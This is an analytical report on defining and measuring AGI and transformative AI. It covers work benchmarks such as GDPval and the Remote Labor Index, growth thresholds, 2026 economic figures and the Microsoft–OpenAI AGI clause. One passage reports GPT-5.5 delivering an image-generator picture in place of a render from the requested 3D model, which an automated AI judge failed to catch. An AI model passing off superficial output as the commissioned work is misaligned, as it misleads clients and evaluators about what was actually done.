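Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 39% and its older GPT-4o 12.5%. OpenAI built the test and published a result in which a competitor won, which is some evidence that the test is fair. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants as task writers, so a model that tied with the experts it accepted might well have beaten a typical member of the occupation.

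Scores have risen quickly since then. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro led in February 2026 with 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 71% but won only 50% of comparisons, so it "outperformed" the experts on most comparisons only if ties counted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ties included.

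When Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. EconoTimes noted that the score was missing from the model's announcement, in which OpenAI instead reported a 72.6% success rate on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The omission isn't evidence of a bad score. The previous models had exceeded 80% on GDPval, which left little room to show improvement, and paying professionals to grade the test is expensive.

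### The cost of checking

GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts on GDPval and 474 times cheaper. Those figures assume that somebody uses the model's work without looking at it. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the gain when an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{H}{M+R+(1-w)H}$$

$H$ is the time the expert would need alone, $M$ the model's time, $R$ the time to review its work, and $w$ the probability that the work is good enough. On average, the experts needed 404 minutes for a task and 109 minutes for a review, while GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for a task. With $w$ at 0.39, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes, so the speed-up falls from a factor of 90 to 1.12. Costs fell by a similarly small factor of 1.18. With GPT-4o, experts would have taken longer than working alone.

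Better models increase the speed-up, but only up to a point. If GPT-5.5's 84.9% is used for $w$ and the times stay the same, the speed-up is about 2.3. Even a model that never failed would reach only 3.6, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each piece of work. Reviews would probably get shorter as experts learned what to look for, but most of the potential gain depends on doing without them. This is why "highly autonomous" matters so much in the Charter's definition. A firm can let a model work unsupervised only if its mistakes are rare and do little harm, and high average quality doesn't guarantee that.

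GPT-5's mistakes in GDPval were mostly mild. When OpenAI had a second group of professionals review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was that its work was usable but worse than the expert's. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. The formula counts such an error as a task to redo, but in a hospital or a bank, a single one could do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved.

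### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

A month after OpenAI introduced GDPval, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) reported much weaker results for AI. The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, bought samples of finished work from freelancers, most of whom they found through the online marketplace Upwork. After cleaning, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project had taken the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

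An AI agent gets the client's brief and the input files, and has to deliver everything the brief asks for. Three evaluators then decide whether the delivery meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote. Evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, perhaps because most of the failures in 2025 were obvious, such as corrupted files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

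The best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 passed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the prices of the accepted projects, and the totals give a real example of the units problem in the imaginary town. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet earned $1,280 and Grok $858.

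In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported automation rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. By November the top score was 41.3%, for Fable 5.2, according to an Anthropic comparison cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The same comparison gave about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, expects severe disruption of work but warns against reading 41.3% as a share of the world's jobs.

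Part of the increase up to mid-2026 came from better test conditions. The first evaluations gave models one hour per project and left out much of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. Later ones allowed up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticized the first agent's work, as a demanding client would, until the first agent fixed it. Better conditions alone weren't enough, since Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the organizers extended the time limit and installed more software. As with ARC-AGI-3, the score measures a model together with its harness.

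In the newer runs, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If every Fable 5 run had reached the cap, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 divided by the acceptance rate of 0.158), which is more than the average price the freelancers charged. Most runs ended below the cap, so the true cost was lower, but neither figure includes the time a client would spend separating the good deliveries from the bad ones.

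The organizers tried to save money by having an AI agent grade the projects. They tuned this judge on earlier models until it matched the human verdicts, then applied it to two new models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture produced from it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was malformed. Noticing this required opening the 3D file, and the AI judges were bad at operating 3D software. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help show which model is ahead, but testing whether a model has reached an AGI threshold requires an accurate absolute score.

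### One model, two pictures

OpenAI's models have results on both tests, and the gap between them is enormous.

| Model | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | None in launch announcement | 20.8% |

Judged by the first column alone, GPT-5.5 might seem to have met the Charter's definition for office work, but the second column suggests it was far from meeting it. GPT-6 Astra's Remote Labor Index result is direct evidence against the strongest claim, because a system that fails four out of five freelance projects does not outperform freelancers at most of their work.

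Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the unit of work. In their view, GDPval covers tasks common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration, and a good score on it indicates that AI can assist people. The Remote Labor Index covers whole projects, so it measures whether AI can replace a person for the length of a contract. Whole projects are harder partly because one bad component can ruin the result. If a project has ten parts, each with an independent 90% chance of being good enough, all ten will be good enough only 35% of the time. Evaluators found that 36% of the agents' deliveries were incomplete and that 15% contained files that contradicted one another, such as two views of a house in which its appearance differed.

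If size were the main reason, agents should do worse on longer projects. They did on GDPval, where their best results were on tasks that take a person under two hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. The models failed to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

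The type of product therefore probably matters more than its size. Most GDPval tasks end in text or an office document. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which ruled out categories such as back-end programming and left a lot of video, audio and 3D design. In one project that Brand and Burnham describe, the client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, which took the freelancer 60 hours. In another, the client wanted an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. AI models have been weaker at such work than at text, and in the first evaluations they also lacked suitable software for it.

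Neither test is a fair sample of paid work, then, and they are biased in opposite directions. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in its wage data, chosen for being digital, and the Remote Labor Index excludes physical labor altogether. Averaging the two scores wouldn't help. A better estimate of the Charter's "most" would weight each kind of work by its hours or wages, as in the town example, but neither test's designers have published one.

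### Adding some of the mess back

Both tests give the AI a clear request and all the files it needs. Office workers have to find out what their boss wants and which of several similar spreadsheets is current. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting their instructions to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

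APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, deliberately includes some of this disorder. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, which take a person about two hours on average. The agent works without web search in a simulated office whose file system contains duplicates, half-finished projects and papers about unrelated clients. For example, it may have to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, when the file system also contains another client's files and some non-European privacy laws. An AI grader then checks its answer against a list of facts that a correct answer must contain.

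In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had the highest score on Mercor's benchmark, at 30%, and also led the Remote Labor Index, with 4%. The 30% is hard to interpret as a share of bankers' or lawyers' work, because Mercor used AI models to help make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham point out that this may have made the tasks unlike the ordinary work of those professions. A test of whether AI can do most of a lawyer's work would need to include easy tasks too, in the same proportion as in the job itself.

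### Work that nobody has put into a test

Much of what experienced workers know is not written down. A sales manager, for example, knows that a certain customer always asks for a discount in December and that the last person to refuse lost the account. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend heavily on such knowledge, along with tasks that need confidential personal data or a company's private software. These exclusions are hard to avoid because outside graders must be able to judge the answer from the materials they are given. However, the exclusions also leave out much of the knowledge that leads firms to value long service.

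Epoch AI, the research organization where Burnham works, has tested models on its own work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Epoch is only one employer, and its research work is unusual, but the result fits Brand and Burnham's expectation that even near-perfect scores on tests of isolated tasks would not amount to replacing whole jobs. They expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

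The tests also leave out work with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between individuals. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and other projects that need contact with the client, as well as team roles such as project management. In all three tests, the agent gets one request and submits one answer, so it can't show a client a draft to check that it is what the client wanted. This makes the tests harder in one respect, because a human freelancer can ask about an unclear brief. It also means that they don't measure persuading, teaching, calming an angry customer or settling a quarrel between departments, which take up much of the day in many jobs.

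The definition's most awkward omission is accountability. An auditor's client pays for a report and for a licensed person who signs it and can be sued if it is wrong. An AI might write better audit reports than any auditor but be unable to provide that signature. If taking responsibility is part of an auditor's work, AI can't outperform auditors at all of it until the law or the insurers change, however capable it becomes. Otherwise, such an AI may already outperform auditors even though firms still employ them to sign.

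## Defining transformative AI by its effect on history

Holden Karnofsky defined advanced AI by the size of the change it causes. This avoids most questions about what counts as part of a job, which people have to answer when they use a definition based on paid work. For example, they have to decide whether an auditor's job includes signing the audit report. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now named Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. The organization wanted to know how many people AI would affect and how deeply, and whether AI could matter as much as the biggest developments in history.

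### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This rough definition leaves a lot of room for judgment, so he added a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions, which concern science, work and AI-centered technology:

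- AI could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main cause of such a transition.
- AI could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI becomes the main cause of such a transition.

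The work condition covers much of the same ground as OpenAI's Charter but is more specific. It specifies the year whose jobs count, limits the cost, and can be met by either share of jobs or share of wages. These two measures can give very different results because pay is so unequal across the world. Suppose the world had 100 workers, 30 in offices earning $50,000 a year and 70 in fields, shops and factories earning $15,000. AI that could do all the office work would cover only 30% of the jobs but 59% of the wages, so it would meet the condition even if it could do none of the other work.

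AI meets the work condition if it can do the work, whether or not anybody uses it, so this condition concerns potential effect. The condition on AI-centered technology concerns realised effect, because the technology must have changed history. The science condition involves both. If an AI designed a cheap fusion reactor by itself in 2030, and cheap power had remade the world economy by 2070, the AI would have been transformative in 2030, but nobody could have been sure of that for decades.

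Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but he acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other. AI that could cheaply do most of the world's 2016 jobs would meet the detailed definition as soon as it was built, but it would not cause a transition if governments immediately banned it. Conversely, AI that sped up research enormously but always needed human scientists for a few steps could help bring about a new industrial revolution without meeting the science condition, which requires AI to be capable of doing the research alone. Karnofsky added that requirement to exclude the AI of 2016, though he thought that scientists and AI might well make faster progress together.

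### Why a narrow system can qualify

Karnofsky wanted a more inclusive term than AGI or "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly exceeds people's in virtually every field. AGI or superintelligence would probably be transformative, since either could do most jobs, but AI with only a few abilities could also change history. It might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, or speed up a single important field. It might also interpret enough data for governments to watch people in ways that once required too many staff, although Karnofsky thought that whether this counted as transformative would depend on the details.

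He included such systems for two reasons. Their benefits and risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. They also added possible routes to TAI that did not require copying most of what a human brain does, which affected how soon he thought TAI might arrive.

The definition also avoids arguments about what AI is like inside, as Open Philanthropy intended. Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra recalled in Daniel Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that people would respond to talk of advanced AI by asking what would happen if it had no feelings or couldn't love. Filan suggested that because the definition says so little about what the program does, it might be hard to know what one was talking about. Cotra agreed that it wasn't concrete and said that her team used more specific pictures when planning, such as a single trained model, or a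 cluster of similar ones, that automates a large number of tasks.

Filan's objection matters for anyone who wants to test a system. A developer can run a model on 55 grid games or 240 freelance projects, but can't run a comparable test of whether it would change history. The developer has to choose an ability to test and then argue that this ability would be enough to do so.

ARC Prize expects agents to transform most of the economy. If they changed it enough, they would be transformative AI, but they would not be AGI by ARC Prize's standard. A person who learned as efficiently as that standard requires would have almost no effect on history.

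### How big the industrial revolution was

Luke Muehlhauser, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who come across Karnofsky's definition underestimate the size of the change Karnofsky meant. He partly blamed the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. The second and third industrial revolutions implied by that phrase are barely visible beside the first on the long-run measures he charted, as are the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

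Muehlhauser's six measures in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* are life expectancy at birth, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person uses (including food, fuel and raw materials), the share of people living in a democracy, and war-making capacity. He also wanted to include happiness and the strength of social ties, but found no data that went back far enough.

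Muehlhauser used war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, though it is an odd measure of human welfare. He reasoned that a society able to fly bombs around the world in a few hours can also fly people and goods. Soldiers, artists and archaeologists have also left unusually good records of war-making capacity. The estimates come from the historian Ian Morris and, like those for energy, cover only the leading regions of East and West.

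Average life expectancy worldwide probably stayed between 25 and 30 years for nearly three millennia before industrialization, but by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. World output per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for local prices, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Muehlhauser expects that a universal cure for cancer would matter vastly less than AI able to automate most human labor.

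Such a transition can be slow to show up in these figures. Historians usually date Britain's industrial revolution from about 1760 to 1830. Two decades after it ended, world output per person was still only 50% above the top of its old range. Someone relying on world statistics in 1830 would have concluded that steam power was not transformative. Muehlhauser allowed for this delay in a footnote, explaining that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact of AI within its forecast period, only a decent chance that AI would by then have more or less "locked in" that impact.

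He assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the changes in his charts, but thought this could well be wrong and would be hard to prove. A definition that requires AI to "bring about" a transition will be hard to apply for the same reason, especially if other technologies are improving at the same time.

### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that writers were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. Consulting firms were already describing AI as transforming finance, while Karnofsky meant a change on the scale of the move from hunting to farming. They proposed sorting such changes into three levels.

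| Level | Change the AI could cause | Comparison from history |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one field such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Equally broad, and extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

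All three levels require a practically irreversible change, meaning one that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity passes this test because hospitals, trade and much else depend on it, so getting rid of it would probably kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons pass because governments can't forget how to make them, and the possibility of using them has permanently changed how great powers deal with each other.

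Requiring a change to be irreversible excludes fashions and temporary booms, but irreversibility alone doesn't make a change transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of things that are hard to reverse include the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have used for well over a century even though better layouts probably exist. Nobody would call the keyboard transformative, so someone still has to judge whether a change is important enough. The paper gives no numerical threshold for this at the lower two levels, although it suggests a general rise in productivity as one sign of the middle level.

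Their middle level is called "transformative AI", but it describes a considerably smaller change than Karnofsky meant by the term. His definition corresponds to their "radically transformative AI". A person who says that AI will be as important as electricity is therefore predicting transformative AI in their sense but not in his, so readers of forecasts need to check which sense the forecaster meant.

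They use the word "potential" at each level because nobody can say in advance whether a given kind of AI will cause a given amount of change. Widespread surveillance was already technically possible when they wrote, but they thought that whether it became a lasting means of suppressing dissent depended more on politics than on technology. The drawback is that potential is easy to claim. They judged that existing AI, if used more widely, could plausibly have narrowly transformative effects through surveillance or swarms of armed drones, but a skeptic could accept all the technical facts and still doubt that conclusion.

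They also asked whether the levels have to come in order. Steam power was used for pumping and factory work before it transformed civilization, while nuclear weapons transformed warfare but little else. If AI could reach the radical level without passing through the lower ones, society would get less warning.

### Growth rates as thresholds

Cotra uses economic growth to quantify "comparable to the industrial revolution". She told Filan that TAI is AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, gives Cotra's threshold as 20–30% a year in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). He calls growth of 30% a year "explosive growth".

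At an annual growth rate $g$, an economy doubles in

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. Small differences in the rate make very large differences within a working life, as the last column shows for an economy that starts at 100.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 149 |
| 3% | 23 years | 181 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 673 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 3,834 |
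| 30% | 2.6 years | 19,005 |

The 30% threshold has some historical basis. According to the estimates in the full study, Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A rise to 30% would be another tenfold increase, like the one that accompanied industrialization. However, Davidson says the ancient figures are very uncertain, and output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% or so since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

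Davidson thinks AI could break this pattern mainly because it could restore a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. The loop broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they got wealthier. If AI could produce ideas as well as people do, the resulting wealth could pay for more computers running more AI, which would produce more ideas. Most papers on long-run growth instead describe a single structural change around the time of the industrial revolution that raised the growth rate once. If they are right, there is less reason to expect AI to raise it again.

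Cotra's threshold refers to growth but doesn't strictly require anyone to observe it. She tries to forecast the arrival of a model that would cause the transition if people ran many copies of it everywhere. She described it as a model that would double the economy within a couple of years if dropped into the present-day world. People can therefore call a model transformative before the growth happens, but they have to rely on someone's economic theory about what would follow.

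Satya Nadella's benchmark, by contrast, requires growth that has already happened. In *Satya Nadella*, his interview with Patel, he dismissed self-declared AGI milestones and said that if AI is like the industrial revolution, the economy should grow the way it did then. People repeat his figure of 10% for the world, but in the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries. An economy growing at 5% takes about 14 years to double, compared with about 7 years at 10%.

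He also said that developed countries grow at about 2%, or roughly zero after inflation. This is a mistake, because the 2% economists usually cite already excludes inflation. Measured against 2% real growth, his standard for developed countries is about two and a half times their normal rate, far below Cotra's tenfold increase. World growth of 10% would still be extraordinary. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, calculated that it would add about $10 trillion of output in the first year.

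Nadella didn't specify how long the growth has to last or how anyone would show that AI caused it. If a single good quarter were enough, the test could easily be met by chance, because growth rates fluctuate. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

### What growth figures leave out

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the value of the goods and services that a country produces for sale, along with government services. World output is the same measure for all countries combined. Both measures leave out many of the effects AI could have.

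If someone uses a free chatbot to write a will that a lawyer would have charged $500 to write, that person is better off, but measured output may fall by $500. A better answer to a medical question, or an evening saved on paperwork, adds nothing to measured output unless someone pays for it. People could gain a great deal from AI in these ways without the economy getting any closer to a growth threshold.

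Measures of economic growth also miss changes in power. A government might use AI to disarm its rivals or track all its critics. That could meet Karnofsky's condition on AI-centered technology even if output kept growing at 2% a year. Nuclear weapons are a good precedent, since they changed international relations without obviously changing the growth rate.

Definitions based on economic growth can fail to count a catastrophe as transformative. If AI helped someone start a pandemic that killed a third of humanity, world output would collapse, and AI would be further from meeting Nadella's or Cotra's threshold. Karnofsky's rough definition handles this case better because it doesn't specify whether the transition is good, and Muehlhauser's charts would show the fall in life expectancy. Davidson says growth itself would not necessarily be good, depending on its effects on people and the planet.

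### The figures for 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government had first estimated 3.4%. An annual rate describes what would happen if the quarter's growth continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. At that pace, the US economy would take more than 16 years to double, compared with seven years for the world economy under Nadella's benchmark.

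Much of the AI-related part of this growth came from building AI. When the first estimate came out, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment was growing at an annual rate of 37.4% and spending on software at 9.6%. GDP includes a new data center when a company builds it, even if it never does anything useful. AI spending also reduced home building, which competed with data centers, and increased imports of computer chips, which statisticians subtract from GDP because the chips come from abroad.

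Output per hour is a better measure of the effect of using AI, since it should rise if AI helps people get more done. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The increase from a year earlier was a much more ordinary 2.4%. The preliminary figure, in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower still.

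Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Growth slowed to 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and has since only returned to its long-run average. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year.

Profits have changed more, with US nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rising 18.7% over the same year. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. One might expect both changes if AI were letting firms produce more without paying more in wages, but higher prices could also have contributed, and the official figures don't separate the causes. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing.

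Programming gives a closer view of what happens between AI doing the work and anyone benefiting from it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. But the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

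A hypothetical example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the 36 hours shrink to 13 and the total falls to 77, so the same team can release 30% more software. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. A large gain in coding speed can therefore produce a much smaller gain in the amount of software released.

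None of these figures comes close to a growth threshold, so AI has not met the definitions that require it to have already had an effect on that scale. The figures are much weaker evidence about AI's potential effect, because poor results in 2026 could mean either that AI isn't yet good enough to transform the economy or that firms have barely begun to use the AI they have.

### Electrification and the diffusion lag

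The diffusion lag is the time between a technology being able to do something and its wide use. Davidson gives electrification as an example. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to switch factories from steam and water power to electricity and to electrify homes.

Factory owners had electric motors for decades before they benefited much from them. A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with one large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The big gains came later, after engineers put a separate motor on each machine. The machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work, often in new single-story buildings. Reorganizing this way required new factories, new habits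 and managers who had thought of doing it.

Economists see the same pattern in other widely used technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that productivity often rises noticeably only after people have made many of the early improvements to a technology and many complementary inventions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will be able to recognize AGI only in retrospect, and they expect AI to take decades to spread. In their account, a new model has little effect until companies build it into products, and those products have little effect until workers change their habits and organizations change how they operate. A better model doesn't automatically speed up these steps. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, caution adds to the delay.

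Nadella has a strong commercial interest in rapid adoption, but he partly agrees with them. He told Patel that deployment would be "a real challenge" because companies have to change their processes. He recalled that before personal computers, email and spreadsheets, a multinational company made its forecasts by sending faxes around, which someone turned into a memo for people to fill in with numbers. A company that bought computers then but only used them to type the memo would have gained very little.

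The best reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, might do some of the reorganizing that adoption requires. A sufficiently capable system could write the software that connects it to a company's records, redesign the workflow, and train the staff. Davidson's scenario depends on AI that can start businesses and run and upgrade factories, so it covers adoption as well as invention. He calculates that at ten times the present speed, electrification would have taken seven years. The spread of mobile phones, from the first commercial model in 1983 to about 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021, would have taken four.

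AI can also use existing computers and networks, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it could match electricity's effect in much less time. New companies could shorten the lag further by organizing around AI from the beginning.

The reply is persuasive for computer-based work, where most of the effort of adopting AI also happens on computers. It is weaker where the delay comes from events in the outside world. AI can design a drug trial in a minute, but doctors still have to wait five years to learn whether patients survive that long. A hospital board may also want a long record of safe use before it trusts a system, and AI can't produce that record quickly.

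These remaining delays matter less the more completely AI automates work. Davidson acknowledges that if people are still essential to some part of discovering and applying new ideas, they may limit the speed of the whole process. His models predict explosive growth most clearly when AI can replace people in every job. In the software example, the 64 hours of other work would limit the gain to 30% however many programmers adopted AI, unless AI could do that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of decades and Davidson's of seven years therefore differ partly because theirs is about AI that people have to fit into their organizations, while his is about AI that can do this itself.

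Open Philanthropy has also used milestones that avoid this dispute. One is the point at which AI "can readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI must be able to do the tasks, and there must be enough computing power to run a copy for everyone who does them now, but no employer needs to have adopted it. By that kind of standard, electricity would have qualified once motors were good enough and power stations could supply them, even if most factories had not yet switched.

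## The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

From July 2019 until April 2026, important parts of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI were due to end once OpenAI built AGI. A dispute about the definition could therefore have cost either company billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's board as judge

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI got money for computing without promising anyone AGI. In a 2018 term sheet, it had already told potential investors that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" after AGI, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*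 (2026).

The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's wording with "systems" changed to "a system", so separate programs for law, accounting and design could not have qualified together. The word "most" remained ambiguous. In the imaginary town of 25 workers, Microsoft would have lost its rights if "most" was measured by tasks, but kept them if it was measured by wages.

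OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft's early agreements gave it no interest in technology developed after AGI (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). OpenAI therefore stood to gain from its own board's declaration of AGI, which would have let it keep its most valuable technology to itself. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying investors their maximum return and saying "bye", leaving them with no legal recourse.

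Microsoft accepted this because hardly anyone in the industry took AGI seriously in 2019, and insiders considered it "a fantasy", according to The Information, a technology news site. The definition also mattered less then, because OpenAI could withhold a product without calling it AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The definition mattered more as Microsoft raised its investment to about $13 billion by early 2023 and built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models.

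### The $100 billion test

The next version of the clause is known only from press reports about unpublished documents. In December 2024 The Information described a 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. In the passage that Willison reproduces, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profit that Microsoft and the other early investors could receive, about $100 billion. Reporters called this "sufficient AGI". It is unclear whether the test replaced the 2019 wording or added a second condition, but OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI.

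The number came from OpenAI's corporate structure. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment and promised anything above the limit to its nonprofit. In a July 2019 email published by the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it would constrain anyone much.

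The $100 billion test makes sense as a rule for repaying investors. Accountants can verify a profit figure but not whether a system "outperforms humans". The test also addressed the investors' most obvious fear, that OpenAI would declare AGI while it still owed them most of their return. Once OpenAI had paid them in full, they would have had little reason to object to losing the technology. On this reading, "sufficient" means sufficient to repay the investors, and the test doesn't measure intelligence.

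A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which came up at the trial, projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion investment. According to GeekWire, a footnote increased that figure by 20% a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $191 billion after four increases. If the AGI threshold rose with it, a system that qualified as AGI one year could have fallen short a few years later for reasons unrelated to AI.

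OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap on Microsoft's return, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all shareholders now own the same ordinary stock. Without a cap, a threshold defined as the maximum that investors could receive had no meaning, unless the contract also gave a fixed dollar amount.

### What profit measures

A company can make $100 billion in profit without AGI. Apple and Saudi Aramco have each earned about that much in a single year by selling phones and oil, and the reported threshold was a running total rather than an annual figure. A chatbot that couldn't do any job from beginning to end could also reach it. With 400 million subscribers and a profit of $5 a month from each, it would earn $24 billion a year and reach $100 billion in a little over four years.

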